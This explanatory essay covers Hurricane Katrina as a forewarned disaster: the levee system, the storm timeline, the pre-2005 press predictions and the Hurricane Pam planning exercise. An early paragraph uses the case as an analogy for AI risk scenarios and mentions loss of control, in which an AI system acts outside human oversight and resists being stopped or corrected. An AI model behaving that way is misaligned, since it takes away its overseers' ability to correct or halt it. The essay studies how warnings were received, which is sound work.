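# Hurricane Katrina as a foretold disaster and a model for an AI catastrophe

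## What happened in New Orleans, and in what sense was it foretold?

Hurricane Katrina struck the US Gulf Coast on 29 August 2005 and flooded about 80% of New Orleans. The water came from the storm surge, seawater that a hurricane's winds push above the normal tide and onto land. It ran over or broke through the city's levees (earth banks) and floodwalls (concrete or steel walls), and it stayed for weeks because much of the city lies below sea level. Nearly 1,400 people died across the region. Adjusted for inflation, Katrina remains the costliest hurricane in US history.

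Scientists, journalists and government planners had described such a flood years before. *Hurricane Katrina* (2006), the report of the main Senate inquiry, by the Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, called the disaster a "forewarned catastrophe". Here, a disaster counts as foretold if people with relevant knowledge publicly described its main features before it happened, even if they gave no date and nobody acted on the description.

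People who study AI risk are interested in Katrina because their field has also published disaster scenarios. One is loss of control, in which an AI system acts outside human oversight and is hard to stop or correct. The disaster predicted for New Orleans did happen, so researchers can check what effect the predictions had beforehand and what people did with them afterwards. The analogy comes from outside the hurricane literature, and the official inquiries into Katrina did not draw it.

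### Why the city floods

The Mississippi River runs through New Orleans, Lake Pontchartrain forms the city's northern edge, and Lake Borgne lies to the east, open to the Gulf of Mexico. Parts of the city and its surroundings are 5 to 10 feet below mean sea level. Levees keep the river and the lakes out, but they also trap rain, so the city pumps its rainwater into canals that run north to Lake Pontchartrain. The Congressional Research Service's *Protecting New Orleans*, a briefing for Congress from January 2006, names the 17th Street, Orleans Avenue and London Avenue canals. When a hurricane raises the lake, the water in the canals rises too, and only the floodwalls along their banks keep it out of the neighbourhoods on either side.

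The ground is also sinking. River sediment compacts with age, and when people drain land to build on it, organic matter in the soil decomposes and the surface drops further. Engineers working for the Army Corps of Engineers (the Corps), the federal agency that designed and built the city's hurricane levees, put the average rate at 0.6 feet a decade. The levees sink with the ground, and by 2005 some stretches were almost two feet below their original height.

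Marsh and swamp used to separate the city from the Gulf. According to *Effects of Environmental and Engineering Changes*, a chapter of the Senate report, Louisiana lost more than 1,900 square miles of coastal land in 70 years, an area about the size of Delaware. Dams upstream hold back the sediment that once rebuilt the coast, and levees carry most of the rest out to deep water. Shipping canals and oil pipelines let in salt water, which kills the plants. Nobody knows exactly how much protection the city lost, but a rough estimate from Hurricane Andrew in 1992 is that each mile of marsh lowers the surge by three inches. After Katrina, researchers at Louisiana State University found that levees behind wetlands had survived much more often than those facing open water.

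The Mississippi River Gulf Outlet, a shipping channel that the government completed in 1965, attracted particular suspicion. It meets another waterway east of the city, and the gap between the levees beside the two channels narrows from about ten miles to a few hundred yards. Critics had warned that this funnel would drive a surge into the city. The Corps' investigators concluded that the outer part of the channel made little difference to the height of Katrina's surge, because the storm was so large, but that the six-mile inner section did carry water from Lake Borgne into New Orleans. The Louisiana researchers calculated currents above eight feet per second in that section, nearly three times the speed at which serious erosion threatens the soil of the adjacent levee. Both groups may well be right, since one studied the height of the surge and the other the speed of the water.

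### Categories, overtopping and breaches

Forecasters rank hurricanes from Category 1 to Category 5 on the Saffir-Simpson scale, which measures sustained wind. The scale is a poor guide to flooding, as Katrina showed. Its winds reached about 175 miles an hour over the Gulf on 28 August, well into Category 5, then fell to about 125, in Category 3, by landfall. Most of New Orleans probably felt only Category 1 or 2 winds. Yet Knabb, Rhome and Brown (2023), in *Tropical Cyclone Report Hurricane Katrina*, the National Hurricane Center's official account, give a surge of 15 to 19 feet in the east of the city and 10 to 14 feet along the lakeshore farther west. At Pass Christian, Mississippi, the high-water mark was 27.8 feet. They attribute the surge mainly to the storm's width, and partly to waves that had built up while it was stronger. Hurricane Camille in 1969 had stronger winds on a similar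 track, but it was compact and raised the water to a comparable height along a much narrower strip of coast.

A surge can get past a levee or floodwall in two ways. In overtopping, water flows over a structure that remains standing, and the flow stops once the surge drops below the top. In a breach, the structure collapses or opens, and water pours through until it is level on both sides. Overtopping can cause a breach by washing away the back of the levee. Most of Katrina's breaches happened this way, though a few floodwalls gave way before the water reached the top.

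Congress authorised the levee system in October 1965, a month after Hurricane Betsy flooded parts of the city. The plan was to build about 125 miles of levees and floodwalls by 1978, at a cost of $85 million. When Katrina arrived, the system was still incomplete and the cost had passed $750 million. The Army Corps of Engineers regularly told the public that the system would protect against a fast-moving Category 3 hurricane. According to *Levees*, the Senate report's chapter on the flood defences, this claim was at best a rough estimate. The Corps had designed the system for a model storm that the US Weather Bureau drew up in 1959, before the Saffir-Simpson scale existed, and never formally compared the storm with the scale. Al Naomi, the project's senior manager, told investigators that the model storm had the winds of a strong Category 2 hurricane, the central pressure of a Category 4 and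 the surge of a Category 3. The Corps shortened this to "Cat 3" for audiences such as the Rotary Club.

### The storm and the week after it

Until Friday 26 August, the forecasts pointed to the Florida panhandle. That afternoon the National Hurricane Center moved the expected track 170 miles west, and Governor Kathleen Blanco declared a state of emergency in Louisiana. The Senate committee's chronology in *Hurricane Katrina* gives the following sequence, in Central time.

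| Date | Events |
|---|---|
| Saturday 27 August | At 4 a.m. forecasters predict a direct hit on New Orleans. Around 1 p.m. Mayor Ray Nagin announces a voluntary evacuation. At 4 p.m. the state turns highway lanes outbound. |
| Sunday 28 August | By 7 a.m. Katrina is a Category 5 hurricane. At 9:30 Nagin makes the evacuation mandatory. At noon the Superdome, a sports stadium, opens as a "refuge of last resort". |
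| Monday 29 August | The eye comes ashore at Buras, southeast of the city, at about 6:10 a.m. Water overtops levees in the east, and the defences on the Industrial, 17th Street and London Avenue canals break. Rescue by boat and helicopter starts in the afternoon. |
| Tuesday 30 August | Nagin opens the Convention Center as a second refuge. The Superdome's plumbing fails completely. |
| Wednesday 31 August | Some federally contracted buses reach the city in the evening. |
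| Thursday 1 September | Buses begin to take the general population out of the Superdome. |
| Friday 2 September | About 1,000 National Guard troops secure the Convention Center and start relief work there. |
| Saturday 3 September | The last people leave the Superdome at 1 p.m. and the Convention Center at 6:30 p.m. |

By the usual estimate, about 80% of residents got out in time. Louisiana's plan called for people on the coast to start leaving 50 hours before a major hurricane, and the forecast of a direct hit came almost exactly 50 hours before landfall. The city's mandatory evacuation order came less than 21 hours before landfall. Officials believed that about 100,000 people in New Orleans had no means of leaving on their own. The city ran transit buses to take them to the Superdome, which was inside the area at risk.

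Those who stayed at home climbed into attics as the water rose, and some had to chop their way out through the roof. More than 20,000 people eventually sheltered in the Superdome, which had no working plumbing. Another 19,000 or so gathered at the Convention Center, which Nagin had opened without supplying food or water, and help did not reach them until Friday. The Senate committee found that news of the levee failures and of the crowd at the Convention Center took hours, and sometimes more than a day, to reach the White House and the senior officials in charge. On Monday Michael Brown, director of the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), promised the state 500 buses within hours, but FEMA did not ask the federal Department of Transportation to send any until early Wednesday.

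The water was up to about 20 feet deep. The Department of the Interior's *Water Resources* explains that it could not drain from land below sea level, and that it spread across the middle of the city as far as the business district. Crews did not finish removing it until 11 October, 43 days after landfall. A second hurricane, Rita, had added more water in the meantime.

Official estimates from 2005 and 2006 put Katrina's death toll at more than 1,800, and many accounts still use that figure. The current count by Knabb and colleagues is 1,392 for all affected states, based mainly on medical logs of more than 1,000 victims from Louisiana and Mississippi. They class 520 of the deaths as direct and 565 as indirect, with over half of the indirect deaths due to heart and circulatory conditions. No cause is on record for the other 307. Because direct deaths are little more than a third of the total,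 comparing a predicted death toll with the real one requires knowing which deaths the prediction included. The damage is estimated at $125 billion in 2005 dollars, with a 90% confidence interval from $97.4 billion to $145.5 billion.

### Who was responsible for what

In American disaster response, the local government acts first, the state steps in when the local government asks, and the federal government normally waits for a request from the state. New Orleans was primarily responsible for evacuating its residents, and its emergency office had a staff of three. The governor commanded the Louisiana National Guard, and the state Department of Transportation and Development had accepted the job of finding vehicles for an evacuation.

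FEMA's task was to organise federal help, including supplies, rescue teams and transport. Since 2003 it had been part of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which was set up after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and led the federal response to disasters of every kind. The DHS secretary, Michael Chertoff, could bypass the system of requests by invoking the national response plan's catastrophe annex, which directed federal agencies to move resources towards a disaster area before anyone asked for them. He did not invoke it before landfall.

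Three bodies shared responsibility for the levees. The Corps designed and built them. The Orleans Levee District, a local body with its own taxes, provided land, paid part of the cost and maintained the finished sections. The state transportation department had to approve any activity that might weaken a levee. On the London Avenue and Orleans Avenue canals, however, the levee district built most of the floodwalls itself, to the Corps' criteria. The Corps had recommended gates at the lake end, which would have kept the surge out at a third to a fifth of the cost of higher floodwalls, but the district and the city's water board feared that closed gates would interfere with pumping during a storm. When the walls along several canals failed in 2005, none of these bodies had a plan for a breach, and at first they disagreed about who should close the gaps.

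### Three kinds of warning

"They were warned" can mean several things, because the warnings came at very different times before the disaster and called for different actions.

People had described the danger in general terms for decades. Hurricane Betsy had flooded some of the same areas in 1965, and the technical literature and the popular press described how exposed the city was, most fully in newspaper and magazine articles in the years just before Katrina. Some technical warnings were more specific. By 2004 at the latest, the National Weather Service had told the Corps that, according to a new surge model, more Category 3 storms than engineers had thought, and even some Category 2 storms, would send water over parts of the levee system. Warnings of this kind cannot give a date, but they can inform decisions that take years, such as how high to build a levee or whether to restore a marsh.

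The main planning exercise was Hurricane Pam, a fictional Category 3 hurricane that federal, state and local officials used in July 2004 to plan for southeast Louisiana. In such an exercise, the people who would have to act on a warning work through the consequences of one imaginary storm, including practical questions about boats, shelters and medical care that a magazine article can leave open.

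Forecasts of a particular storm give days of warning. Katrina's were very accurate about location. Every official forecast from Friday afternoon onwards had the storm crossing the coast of Mississippi or southeastern Louisiana, and the one made 48 hours ahead missed its position by only 56 nautical miles, less than half the usual error. The surge forecast of 18 to 22 feet, and up to 28 in places, also proved quite accurate. Errors in the wind speed forecasts were larger than average. The forecasts were weakest on the levees. On Sunday morning Max Mayfield, the Hurricane Center's director, told federal and state officials that no model could predict with confidence whether water would top them. An official forecast that it might do so followed at 4 p.m. A DHS assessment that raised the possibility of breaches as well as overtopping went to the White House at 12:47 a.m. on Monday, less than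 six hours before landfall and well after the highway evacuation had ended.

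## What did newspapers and magazines predict before 2005?

Between October 2001 and October 2004, journalists at two magazines, two newspapers and a radio network each described at length a hurricane that would push water over the levees and flood New Orleans. Several of them started with Hurricane Georges, which was heading for the city in September 1998 until it turned east shortly before landfall. Its waves still came within a foot of the top of the lakefront levees.

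### The first articles, in 2001

*Drowning New Orleans*, an article by Mark Fischetti in the October 2001 issue of *Scientific American*, warned that a big, slow-moving hurricane would put the city under 20 feet of water. The flood would cut the few roads out and trap a million people inside the levees and another million in the surrounding communities. The article opens in a room stacked with 10,000 new body bags. Walter Maestri, who ran emergency management in suburban Jefferson Parish, expected to find "a lot of dead bodies" once the water went down. Scientists at Louisiana State University (LSU) had modeled hundreds of possible storm tracks on computers and thought more than 100,000 people could die.

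Most of the article, including its proposed remedies, is about the vanishing delta. Experts had quarrelled for years before Hurricane Georges. Corps staff sometimes treated academics' talk of disaster as a pitch for research money, and academics sometimes replied that the Corps' answer to everything was more dirt and concrete. After Georges, state officials, federal agencies and all 20 coastal parishes agreed on Coast 2050, a $14 billion plan to restore the coast. The experts Fischetti interviewed wanted to start by cutting gated channels through the river levees, so that silty water could rebuild the marshes, and by piling sand onto the barrier islands. They also favoured gates across the two straits that join Lake Pontchartrain to the Gulf, but thought the cost would make it hard to win support for them.

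*Keeping Its Head Above Water* (Berger, 2001), published in the *Houston Chronicle* on 1 December 2001, gave a similar account with different numbers. It predicted that at least 250,000 people would fail to get out and that about one in ten of them would die, or about 25,000 people, a quarter of the LSU figure. A Category 3 hurricane would be enough to cause this, and pumping the city dry would take six to 16 weeks. The experts Berger cited also wanted to rebuild the delta, starting with a $2 billion to $3 billion plan to divert river sediment.

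Berger reported that earlier in 2001 FEMA had ranked a New Orleans hurricane among the three most likely catastrophic disasters facing the country, along with an earthquake in San Francisco and a terrorist attack on New York. The list looked prophetic because the attack had happened by the time the article appeared. But the ranking may have been less exact than Berger's account suggests, since FEMA's director, Joe Allbaugh, told the New Orleans paper in 2002 that "a half-dozen or so" possible catastrophes worried him, including one in New Orleans.

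### How "Washing Away" came to be written

For years, *The Times-Picayune*, the New Orleans daily, limited its hurricane coverage to advice at the start of each season and minor updates, according to Gateway Journalism Review's *Environmental reporter warned of challenges before Katrina*. Mark Schleifstein, its environment reporter, wanted to tell readers what a catastrophic storm would do. In 2001 the editors finally met to discuss the idea, and one of them called the proposed coverage "more of Schleifstein's disaster porn". Schleifstein recalls answering that the 100,000 residents without cars ought to know how little chance they had of getting out in time.

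The editors agreed on condition that the reporters shift the focus away from the worst case. Schleifstein, now working with John McQuaid of the paper's Washington bureau, found the new angle at a briefing a National Weather Service modeller gave the Corps. In one run of the updated surge model, a Category 2 storm put water over the levees in eastern New Orleans. The older version had left out the lost wetlands and the sinking of the levees. Most residents still trusted the Corps' Category 3 claim, so the reporters built the series around how the risk had grown. The paper also hired Lee Butler, an engineer who had helped develop surge modelling at a Corps research station, to make an independent estimate.

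### Five days in June 2002

The Times-Picayune's *Washing Away* ran in five parts from Sunday 23 June to Thursday 27 June 2002.

The first part, *In Harm's Way* (McQuaid and Schleifstein, 2002), argued that New Orleans's flood defences had also made the city more vulnerable. It reported that sinking land and rising seas had together lowered the delta by about two feet relative to the sea in 60 years. The levees and walls around the city averaged about 16 feet, but a Category 4 or 5 hurricane could raise a surge of 20 to 30 feet, so the city had no defence against the strongest storms.

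The reporters then checked what the Corps said about weaker hurricanes. Using calculations from the early 1960s, the Corps rated the lakefront levees for a 300-year flood and those in the east for a 200-year flood, which has a 1 in 200 chance of happening in any given year. Butler broadly agreed about the lakefront, but estimated that in the east even a 100-year flood would reach 16.3 feet above sea level. The levees there stood 17.5 to 19 feet high, but waves on top of such a flood would wash over them. If Butler was right, the chance of water washing over the eastern levees at least once in 30 years was about 26%, not the 14% that the Corps' rating implied.

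The Corps rejected Butler's numbers but had no current ones of its own. Its engineers thought the computer model exaggerated the surge where two levees meet at an angle, because it left out water flowing back along the bottom. Joannes Westerink, a modeller at the University of Notre Dame who was working on the Corps' new study, expected this return flow to make little difference. Jay Combe, the coastal engineering chief of the Corps' New Orleans district, told the paper that the government's wheels "grind slow". The Corps had no clear mandate to reassess a levee design after construction, and a 1996 attempt had broken down, partly over the same argument about the model.

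Monday's part, "The Big One", dealt with the evacuation and the flood. Evacuating the region would take 72 to 84 hours, but three days before landfall a forecast could be wrong by 250 miles in either direction. Officials would have to order people out before they knew where the storm would hit, and each false alarm would make residents less willing to leave the next time. Fewer than half of the city's residents had left before Hurricane Georges, and the 80-mile drive to Baton Rouge had taken six hours.

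The city planned to send buses along their normal routes to pick up the 100,000 people without cars, gather them at the Superdome and drive them to shelters farther north. Charley Ireland, who had recently retired as deputy head of the city's emergency office, said this was "never going to happen". He counted perhaps 500 buses with about 40 seats each, enough for 20,000 people at a time. When the Florida Keys tried a similar plan during Hurricane Georges, only five of the 25 listed drivers turned up. The Red Cross refused to open shelters anywhere in the area at risk. Terry Tullier, the acting director of the emergency office, said officials owed residents the truth that "a lot of people are going to die".

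McQuaid and Schleifstein took their description of the flood mainly from Joseph Suhayda, an LSU engineer who had built a computer model of it. In the worst case, a large hurricane approaches from due south. For two days its outer winds drive Gulf water through canals and straits into Lake Pontchartrain, raising the lake by 5 to 8 feet. As the eye passes just east of the city, the wind over the lake starts blowing from the north and pushes the water against the lakefront levees, with waves of 5 to 10 feet on top. Water pours over the levees, fills the low ground first and runs south until it piles up against the higher levee along the river. Suhayda mentioned that a levee might also break, but said nobody expected it. The series mostly covered the height of the levees and said very little about their strength, though a photograph caption noted that the drainage canals would give the lake "a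 beeline" to the heart of the city.

The reporters wrote that the water could be up to 30 feet deep. They added a 20-foot surge to ground 10 feet below sea level, so the figure applies to the lowest streets at the peak of an extreme storm. They expected 200,000 people or more to stay behind. Thousands would drown in their homes or cars, and survivors would wait on roofs, perhaps for several days, with little food or fresh water. John Clizbe, a vice-president of the American Red Cross, expected between 25,000 and 100,000 deaths. The next disaster on the Red Cross list was an earthquake in Missouri, with 14,000 expected deaths.

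A graphic in the series based on Suhayda's model, *Hurricane Georges Flood Threat to New Orleans*, showed a much less extreme flood. In this scenario, Georges took the track that forecasters had expected two days before landfall, as a Category 3 storm that weakened over land. The lake levees held, but water still got into the city. As Schleifstein remembers the result, more than half the metropolitan area would have been under 4 to 8 feet of water, while the flood in the series' other scenario was several times deeper.

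Draining the city would be slow because the flood would submerge its own pumps. Combe calculated that the six dredges used after Hurricane Betsy would need 44 hours to remove half an inch of water from the metropolitan area. Blowing holes in the levees would be faster. Openings totaling half a mile in width would drain the water to the level of the lake in a day, and openings totaling 100 feet would take four weeks. Crews would have to pump out the rest, which Combe expected to take six months in Jefferson Parish and longer in parts of New Orleans.

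On Tuesday, in "Exposure's Cost", McQuaid and Schleifstein argued that Louisiana was already paying for a disaster that had not happened. Sixty insurers had offered cover in southern Louisiana before Hurricane Andrew in 1992, but only 16 still did. Most of Jefferson Parish's public property was uninsured. Woody Crews, a New Orleans insurance executive, estimated that a catastrophic flood would cause $100 billion to $150 billion in damage.

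Wednesday's part, "Tempting Fate", was about the Corps. Scientists blamed its projects for between a third and more than half of the past century's coastal erosion, and the Corps was now to lead the repairs. Randy Hanchey, a former Corps engineer in charge of the state's restoration programme, replied that Louisiana had lobbied for every one of those projects and said "it's a mistake we all made". The same day's paper also described one occasion when officials acted in time on a surge model's forecast. As Hurricane Georges approached in 1998, Suhayda and a colleague, Vibhas Aravamuthan, entered the forecast track into their program. Two hours later they had a map showing water coming over a low point on the edge of Jefferson Parish. They told local officials, who hurried sandbags to the spot.

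The last part, "Cost of Survival", reviewed the remedies, beginning with Coast 2050. An editorial at the end of the series endorsed that plan and called doing nothing "simply unacceptable". The Corps was studying whether to raise the levees to withstand Category 4 and 5 storms, and thought gates at the entrances to the lake were worth reconsidering. Suhayda wanted a wall across New Orleans and Jefferson Parish, rising to 30 feet above sea level, with a "community haven" on the river side for people who could not leave. State officials hoped to make all new public buildings near the coast strong enough to serve as shelters, as charities had done in Bangladesh.

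Coast 2050 did little to address the flood described in "The Big One". The reporters acknowledged that erosion mainly worsens the effects of weak storms and glancing blows, and that a large hurricane could devastate the region even if the coast were as it had been a century earlier. Denise Reed, a coastal scientist at the University of New Orleans, thought the full plan might restore protection to its level of 40 years before, roughly the time of the Betsy flood. The levee study, the wall and the buses were more relevant to the worst case, but they lacked a coalition like the one that supported restoring the marshes.

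### Radio reports and National Geographic

*The New York Times* published two shorter warnings in 2002, an article by Jon Nordheimer in April and a column by Adam Cohen in August. Cohen wrote that New Orleans "could fill up like a cereal bowl", as quoted in Columbia Journalism Review's *Prescient Warnings of New Orleans' Fate Were Numerous* (2005).

In September, the public broadcaster NPR aired the series *Nature's Revenge* nationally (Zwerdling, 2002). In it, Suhayda held a measuring rod against a building in the French Quarter and extended it to 20 feet to show how deep the water would be after a Category 5 hurricane. Maestri, who had just taken part in an exercise with an imaginary storm of that strength, thought 40,000 people could die, a figure that had risen to 50,000 by the end of the report. Combe, whose superiors had told him to work out how to get a flooded New Orleans running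 again, said, "I think of 100,000."

Zwerdling put the chance of such a hurricane at about one in six over 50 years, or roughly 1 in 275 a year, which is close to the Corps' estimate for the lakefront levees. State and federal officials wanted billions of dollars for wetlands, but that work would take decades to show results. Suhayda offered the walled haven as a stopgap. Someone would have to close its steel gates on people who arrived late. A television version aired on 20 September with the same reporter and measuring rod, according to the transcript in Bill Moyers Journal's *The Disappearing Delta* (2002).

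In October 2004, ten months before Katrina, *National Geographic* published Bourne's "Gone with the Water" (*Louisiana's Wetlands*, 2004). Bourne describes the disaster in the past tense and reveals only afterward that it has not happened yet. In his account, more than a million people leave, but 200,000 stay because they are old, ill, homeless, without a car or want to party. The lake spills over its levee, the water reaches 25 feet in places, and people climb onto their roofs. Thousands drown, and thousands more die of dehydration and disease while they wait for rescue.

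Suhayda worried most about a storm that grew from Category 3 to Category 5 in the last three days before landfall, after the time for ordering an evacuation had largely passed. The rest of the article is about wetlands. The proposed remedy was again to let the river rebuild the marshes, but the Bush administration had balked at the $14 billion cost and supported spending up to $2 billion over ten years.

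The table compares the worst case in each of the five main accounts.

| Account | Storm | Water depth | People left behind | Deaths | Time to drain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific American, October 2001 | Large and slow-moving, no category given | 20 feet | 1 million in the city, 1 million nearby | More than 100,000 | Not given |
| Berger, December 2001 | Category 3 or above | 20 feet | 250,000 or more | One in ten of those left behind | 6 to 16 weeks |
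| McQuaid and Schleifstein, June 2002 | Category 4 or 5 | 20 to 30 feet | 200,000 or more | 25,000 to 100,000 | 6 months or more |
| Zwerdling, September 2002 | Category 5 | 20 to 30 feet | Not given | 20,000 to 100,000 | Not given |
| Bourne, October 2004 | Category 5 | Up to 25 feet | 200,000 | 50,000 | 2 months |

### Shared sources

The five accounts agree closely, but they are not fully independent evidence because the journalists often talked to the same people. Suhayda appears in four of the five, and three rely mainly on him to explain the flood. Maestri also appears in four, though Berger quoted him from *Scientific American* and said so. Four also used Shea Penland, a geologist at the University of New Orleans, as a source.

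Some of the numbers also have a common origin. Fischetti wrote that four miles of marsh lower a surge by a foot, and Berger wrote that two miles lower it by half a foot. Both match the rough estimate from Hurricane Andrew.

The death tolls are the weakest part of these predictions. The estimates run from 20,000 to more than 100,000, and none of the journalists explained how anyone had calculated them. Some are inconsistent even within a single article. Maestri told McQuaid and Schleifstein that 5 to 10% of the people who stayed would die. The two journalists expected 200,000 people to stay, which implies 10,000 to 20,000 deaths, fewer than the lowest Red Cross estimate they printed in the same day's paper.

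The evidence that the city could flood was more independent. At least three surge models were in use: the LSU program, the Weather Service's SLOSH and the Corps' AdCirc. Their results sometimes differed. When modellers simulated Hurricane Betsy over the landscape of 2002, SLOSH predicted up to 8 feet of water in parts of New Orleans, while AdCirc showed no flooding inside the levees. The Weather Service preferred to err on the high side because it used SLOSH to plan evacuations. But the dispute was about storms like Betsy. The Corps had good reason to defend its levees, yet it never said that they would keep out a Category 4 or 5 surge. Zwerdling looked for scientists who would say that the predictions would probably never come true, and found none.

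The campaign for restoration money may partly explain that unanimity. Colleagues had told Suhayda that he was "too honest" and that his remarks could hurt the cause. The campaign gives little reason to doubt that the city was exposed, because the heights of the land and the levees could be measured, but it probably influenced which remedies the public heard about most.

### How people received the warnings

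The response in New Orleans was mild. Three days after the series ended, the paper printed a letter from Mary Harrison, a resident who accepted the advice to leave but complained that "no one is saying where to go". When her household fled Hurricane Georges, the nearest lodging they could find was in Memphis, Tennessee. The residents Zwerdling met in the French Quarter knew about the danger but tended to shrug it off. One who planned to stay said, "The worst I could do is die." In a 2003 poll by LSU researchers, 31% of New Orleans residents said they would stay in the city even for a Category 4 hurricane, according to *New Orleans' delicate balance came apart in storm*.

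"Washing Away" won journalism awards. The radio reports drew a few letters calling them sensationalistic, and NPR colleagues nicknamed their reporter, Daniel Zwerdling, "Danny Doom". A year after Katrina, an interviewer for Third Coast Festival's *Behind the Scenes with Daniel Zwerdling* asked him whether the broadcasts had affected the city's preparedness. He answered "No", and added that they had encouraged some of the scientists who were trying to raise the alarm. Schleifstein is more positive, and points to big improvements in the highway evacuation plan between "Washing Away" and the storm, but doesn't claim that the series caused them.

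Officials did not dispute the main warning, and many had given it themselves. Allbaugh, Tullier, Maestri and the Corps' engineers spoke on the record about a flood that would overwhelm them. They responded mostly with further study. The Corps was re-examining its levees, and FEMA had started working with state and local agencies on a plan for a Category 5 strike, which Louisiana's emergency managers had wanted for years. In June 2002 Michael Lowder, FEMA's chief of policy and planning for disaster response, expected a preliminary report within a few months.

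## What was the Hurricane Pam exercise, and what became of its findings?

In June 2002, FEMA's Michael Lowder predicted that a preliminary report on a New Orleans hurricane would be ready within a few months, but FEMA had already refused further money for the work. More than 300 officials produced the first draft of a response plan during the Hurricane Pam exercise. The draft appeared in August 2004, and the officials were still filling its gaps when Katrina formed a year later.

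### Five years of requests

According to *Hurricane Pam*, the Senate report's chapter on the exercise, the idea came from the near miss of Hurricane Georges in 1998. In the autumn of 1999 Colonel Michael Brown, assistant director of Louisiana's emergency office and no relation to the later FEMA director, called a meeting to work out what would have happened if Georges had not turned away. FEMA's regional office, the Corps, other state agencies and the parishes took part. They soon concluded that a slow-moving Category 3 hurricane would be enough to cause a catastrophe. On 14 August 2000 Brown asked FEMA to pay for a plan covering rescue, evacuation, shelter, supplies and repairs, but FEMA did not respond.

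Joe Allbaugh became FEMA's director in 2001, visited New Orleans that spring and was surprised to find no federal plan for such a storm. In August he asked for a new proposal. Ron Castleman, who ran the regional office, told headquarters that the project "could save many lives". The proposal described 14 to 17 feet of water in the city and 300,000 to 500,000 people trapped by the flood. Its top priority was to find out how many people would need to evacuate, where they lived and whether the existing evacuation plans would work. The contractor was also supposed to identify pick-up points for people without cars.

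In October 2001 FEMA paid URS Corporation, a large contractor, $97,000 to gather information. State and federal officials held their first project meeting that December. They wanted an operational plan setting out what local government could do, what the state could and could not do, and what the federal government would have to supply. They already expected a hurricane to strand 250,000 to 350,000 people, and thought hospitals would struggle to evacuate patients.

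Funding for the exercise ran out almost at once. Sean Fontenot, who later led the exercise for Louisiana, described the delays at a January 2006 hearing, published as the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs' *Preparing for a Catastrophe* (2006). In his written statement, Fontenot (2006) said FEMA headquarters had announced in January 2002 that a budget shortfall ruled out further funding. Hurricane Lili revived the project that December, but headquarters turned it down again. Senate investigators also attributed the delays to FEMA's transfer of staff to homeland security work, difficult negotiations over a subcontract with LSU, and disagreement between state and federal officials about the scope. URS used its fee to produce flood maps and a paper on long-term shelter, which assumed that draining the city could take up to a year.

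On 18 November 2003, state and FEMA officials briefed General John Gordon, the White House's deputy national security adviser, in New Orleans. Fontenot recalled that Gordon was "astonished" to hear that no plan existed and promised to help find money. Gordon reported on the meeting to the White House. Additional views printed with *Hurricane Katrina*, which are not findings of the whole committee, criticised the White House for knowing about this scenario and failing to make sure the federal government was ready for it.

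FEMA headquarters announced on 17 March 2004 that it had money for the project. The state and FEMA had to spend it by 30 September. Fontenot said at the hearing that he understood Gordon had helped to obtain the money, though in an interview two weeks earlier he had been unsure where it came from.

### Writing a plan by holding an exercise

Emergency managers normally write a plan, train people to use it and then test it in an exercise. Madhu Beriwal was the president of IEM, the Baton Rouge consultancy that FEMA hired to run the Hurricane Pam exercise. In *Preparing for a Catastrophe* (2006), she estimated that the full cycle takes two and a half to four and a half years. IEM had 53 days to get ready. The organisers could not wait any longer because August and September are the worst months for hurricanes in the Gulf.

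They therefore decided to reverse the usual order and present a detailed imaginary disaster to the people who would have to respond to a real one, ask them to decide what to do, and use their decisions as the first draft of a plan. Fontenot objected at first but changed his mind because planners often don't consult the people who have to carry out their plans, and the resulting plans tend to be unusable. The parishes, the state and the federal government already had their own emergency plans, and the new document was meant to connect them.

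The exercise ran from 16 to 23 July 2004 in Baton Rouge. FEMA and state officials spent the first three days working out what the state would request, and what the federal government would move into place, before landfall. Participants from 15 federal agencies, 20 state agencies, 13 parishes and five voluntary organisations joined them for the other five days, which covered the aftermath.

Each morning a National Weather Service forecaster described the storm's progress and IEM described the damage. The participants then split into groups. Six groups kept the same topics all week, including search and rescue, shelter and medical care, while three more took on new problems each day. Every group had a facilitator and a note-taker, and had to complete part of a standard template before finishing for the day. Fontenot did not expect a finished plan and would have counted 70% of one as a success.

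FEMA's director, Louisiana's governor and the mayor of New Orleans did not take part. Mark Wallace, who had helped to design the exercise for FEMA, told Senate staff that it would have achieved more if they had, because they could have made binding agreements. Wayne Fairley of FEMA's regional office replied at the hearing that the officials who did come could take the findings back to their superiors. It is unclear how far up the government the findings went. In September 2005 FEMA's director, Michael Brown, assumed that the report had gone to his superiors at DHS but could not say that either of its secretaries had received it. He was "almost sure it didn't go to the White House", according to the Sun Journal (2005).

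### Why the exercise left out evacuation

Fontenot's original proposal had 14 parts, including evacuation before landfall. In early April 2004 FEMA officials said the proposal was too expensive, and the state dropped evacuation and five other topics. FEMA also considered the planned 14 days too expensive, so the organisers cut the exercise to eight.

The budget forced the state to drop something, and it chose evacuation. FEMA witnesses told the Senate committee that other studies, and the state and local plans, had already covered evacuation. Hardly anyone had planned for the days after landfall, so they thought the money would do more good there. Fairley told investigators about evacuation that the state "felt that they had that segment in hand". Beriwal did not object, because every hurricane exercise she knew of in the region over the previous 20 to 25 years had been about evacuation.

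These explanations are compatible, but the earlier studies had described the problem without solving it. One of them, which FEMA's regional office summarised in May 2002, gave the familiar figure of about 100,000 people without transport. The work of finding vehicles and drivers for them was still unfinished in July 2005. When asked about the decision in hindsight, Fairley agreed that evacuation was "a very important element".

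The exercise also left out levee breaches. Senator Susan Collins, who chaired the hearing, said the state had excluded them because FEMA reduced the budget. Government Executive's *Funding shortfalls cited for setbacks in storm response drill* (2006) reports that she also said the cuts led to a less severe storm. But Fontenot said he had asked for a Category 3 storm to show that a catastrophe did not require a Category 4 or 5.

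The draft plan points to another reason. Its chapter on draining the city assumes no levee breaches and calls this "the worst case situation", presumably because intact levees would hold the floodwater in after the surge had gone down. That is reasonable for planning drainage, but breaches make the flood itself worse.

### The imaginary storm

Fontenot asked the National Weather Service for a slow hurricane that would approach from the southeast and send water over the levees. The simulated storm was a version of Hurricane Georges that did not turn. It had winds of 120 miles an hour, dropped 20 inches of rain and left New Orleans under 10 to 20 feet of water. IEM then estimated the consequences for each of the 13 parishes. The organisers wanted the worst case to be plausible because they feared participants would otherwise spend the week arguing about the numbers.

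| Consequence | Estimate for Hurricane Pam |
|---|---|
| People in the area, including 200,000 tourists | 1.9 million |
| Share who leave before landfall | 36% |
| Deaths | 61,290 |
| Injuries | 187,862 |
| Illnesses | 196,395 |
| Residents displaced | Over 1.1 million |
| Buildings collapsed | 233,986 |
| Debris | 12.5 million tons |
| Damage to homes and businesses in Louisiana | $40 billion |
| Schoolchildren displaced | 252,327 |

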